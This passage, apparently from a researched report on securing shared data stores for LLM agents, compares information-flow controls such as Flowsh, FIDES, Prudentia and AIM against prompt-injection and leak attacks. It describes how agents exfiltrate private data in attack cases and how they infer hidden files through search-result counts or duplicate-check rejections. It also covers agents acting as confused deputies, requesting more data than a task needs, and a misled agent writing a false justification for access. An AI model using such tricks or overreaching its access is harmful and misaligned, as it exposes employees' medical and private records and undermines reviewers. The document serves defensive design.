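Even with nobody to approve requests, none of 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh, while all 51 succeeded against the unrestricted setup. Without approvals, Flowsh completed 6 of 27 runs of office tasks that needed both private and untrusted data, and all 24 runs of the other office tasks. With approvals, the agents took 25 to 34 percent longer than in the unrestricted setup.

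The settings in these tests again let an agent send private data anywhere if it had read only trusted material. They would not have stopped the coding agents in the PixelLeak case if those agents had read only trusted material. Kim and colleagues note that a firm can remove this exception, but they expect that doing so would lead to more requests for approval, and to fewer completed tasks when nobody is available to approve them.

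Flowsh's labels mainly restrict where data goes after an agent reads it, while a closed store's grants restrict who can read it. A firm could use both, so that a mistaken grant would not automatically leak data outside the firm.

### Summaries from several sources

An agent often writes one summary from files with different readers. Under FIDES, only people who may read every source may read the summary. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

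The same rule, applied to ticket 4471, could make a summary almost useless. Suppose the employee may read both the medical status and the calendar note, the benefits agent may read only the medical status, and the calendar and travel agents may read only the calendar note. Then only the employee may read a summary of both, even if it mentions nothing medical.

Flowsh makes this problem worse. It records a file as read once a command opens it, even if the command uses none of the contents, and it gives each file's contents a single label. Opening one unnecessary file can therefore restrict everything the command writes.

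Agents can avoid some of this by writing separate outputs for separate readers. If the calendar agent writes its note before anyone gives it medical information, the note needs no medical label. Starting a new copy of an agent for each ticket also helps, because the new copy has not read the previous employee's files. Someone still needs to decide whether to release a summary that combines private sources.

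Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let Prudentia remove privacy labels from data in general. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve the particular action. Much the same reasoning supports deciding on access when someone asks for a file instead of when an agent writes it.

### What a search can reveal

A search can reveal closed files without returning them. Suppose a system finds the 20 closest matches and then removes those the agent isn't allowed to read. An agent that receives only 13 results can infer that seven hidden files matched its query. It might learn what they are about by trying "surgery", "pregnancy" and "dialysis" in turn. It may also miss permitted files that ranked just outside the top 20.

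In AIM, Johnson and colleagues apply the permission filter inside the search index, so another user's private memories are never among the candidates and can't take up places in the results.

Duplicate checks can also reveal information, because many stores reject or merge a new record that closely matches an old one. The travel agent could write "the insurer refused the treatment" and learn from a rejection that such a record already exists. AIM therefore compares a private memory only with the same user's other private memories. This protects users from one another but doesn't protect one user's agents from one another, so the design for ticket 4471 would need to compare each new record only with files that the agent writing it may read.

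People can also read stored data by asking an assistant about it. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, viewers can't edit a shared workspace, but they can ask an AI about its contents and the underlying data. The assistant should use only data that the person asking is allowed to read. If it uses its own wider access, it becomes a confused deputy and could reveal data that the person isn't allowed to read.

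Expiry needs similar care, because search indexes, caches and summaries may keep information after its grant has ended or its owner has deleted it.

### Agents that ask for too much

An agent may request a whole folder when it needs one line, because more information might help. In FIDES's tests, for example, one task specified which Slack channel to use, but the agent fetched the list of all channels anyway. The list came from an untrusted source, so reading it restricted what the agent could do next.

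Before Prudentia's planning model opens a variable, it must explain why it needs the contents and list the actions it intends to take afterward. Among tasks whose plans did not depend on the hidden data, the share completed without human help rose by up to 25 percentage points, which Kolluri and colleagues attribute to avoiding unnecessary reads.

A storage system could require an agent to explain why it needs data before it considers granting access. If the travel agent wrote "I need the calendar note to choose a flight", the system could offer that note rather than the whole folder. But a misled agent could write a convincing false explanation, so the system should check what it can verify, such as whether the firm has assigned this copy of the agent to ticket 4471, and treat the explanation as information for a reviewer.

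### Who approves a grant?

Asking a person about everything can lead to approval fatigue. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that users approve about 93 percent of permission requests in Claude Code and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones users approved.

Leaving the decision to the agent that owns the file is risky too. An agent that shares a medical record carelessly in a message would probably approve a request for it just as carelessly. A safer arrangement would let agents refuse or narrow a grant but not approve requests that the firm's rules don't cover. Only those requests would need a person's decision.

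Flowsh gives some idea of how much this could reduce a reviewer's work. In 39 of 45 attacks, its first request for approval concerned the attack itself, so the reviewer had not already approved a series of harmless requests. Real reviewers would make mistakes, but the experiment used an ideal one who approved every harmless action and refused every action the attack had influenced.

A reviewer also needs to know what the request would reveal. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't alter. For a shared store, the reviewer should also see which related files the agent has already read, since the next file might complete a combination leak. Kim and colleagues say it is still unverified whether Flowsh's information about data flows helps people make better decisions.
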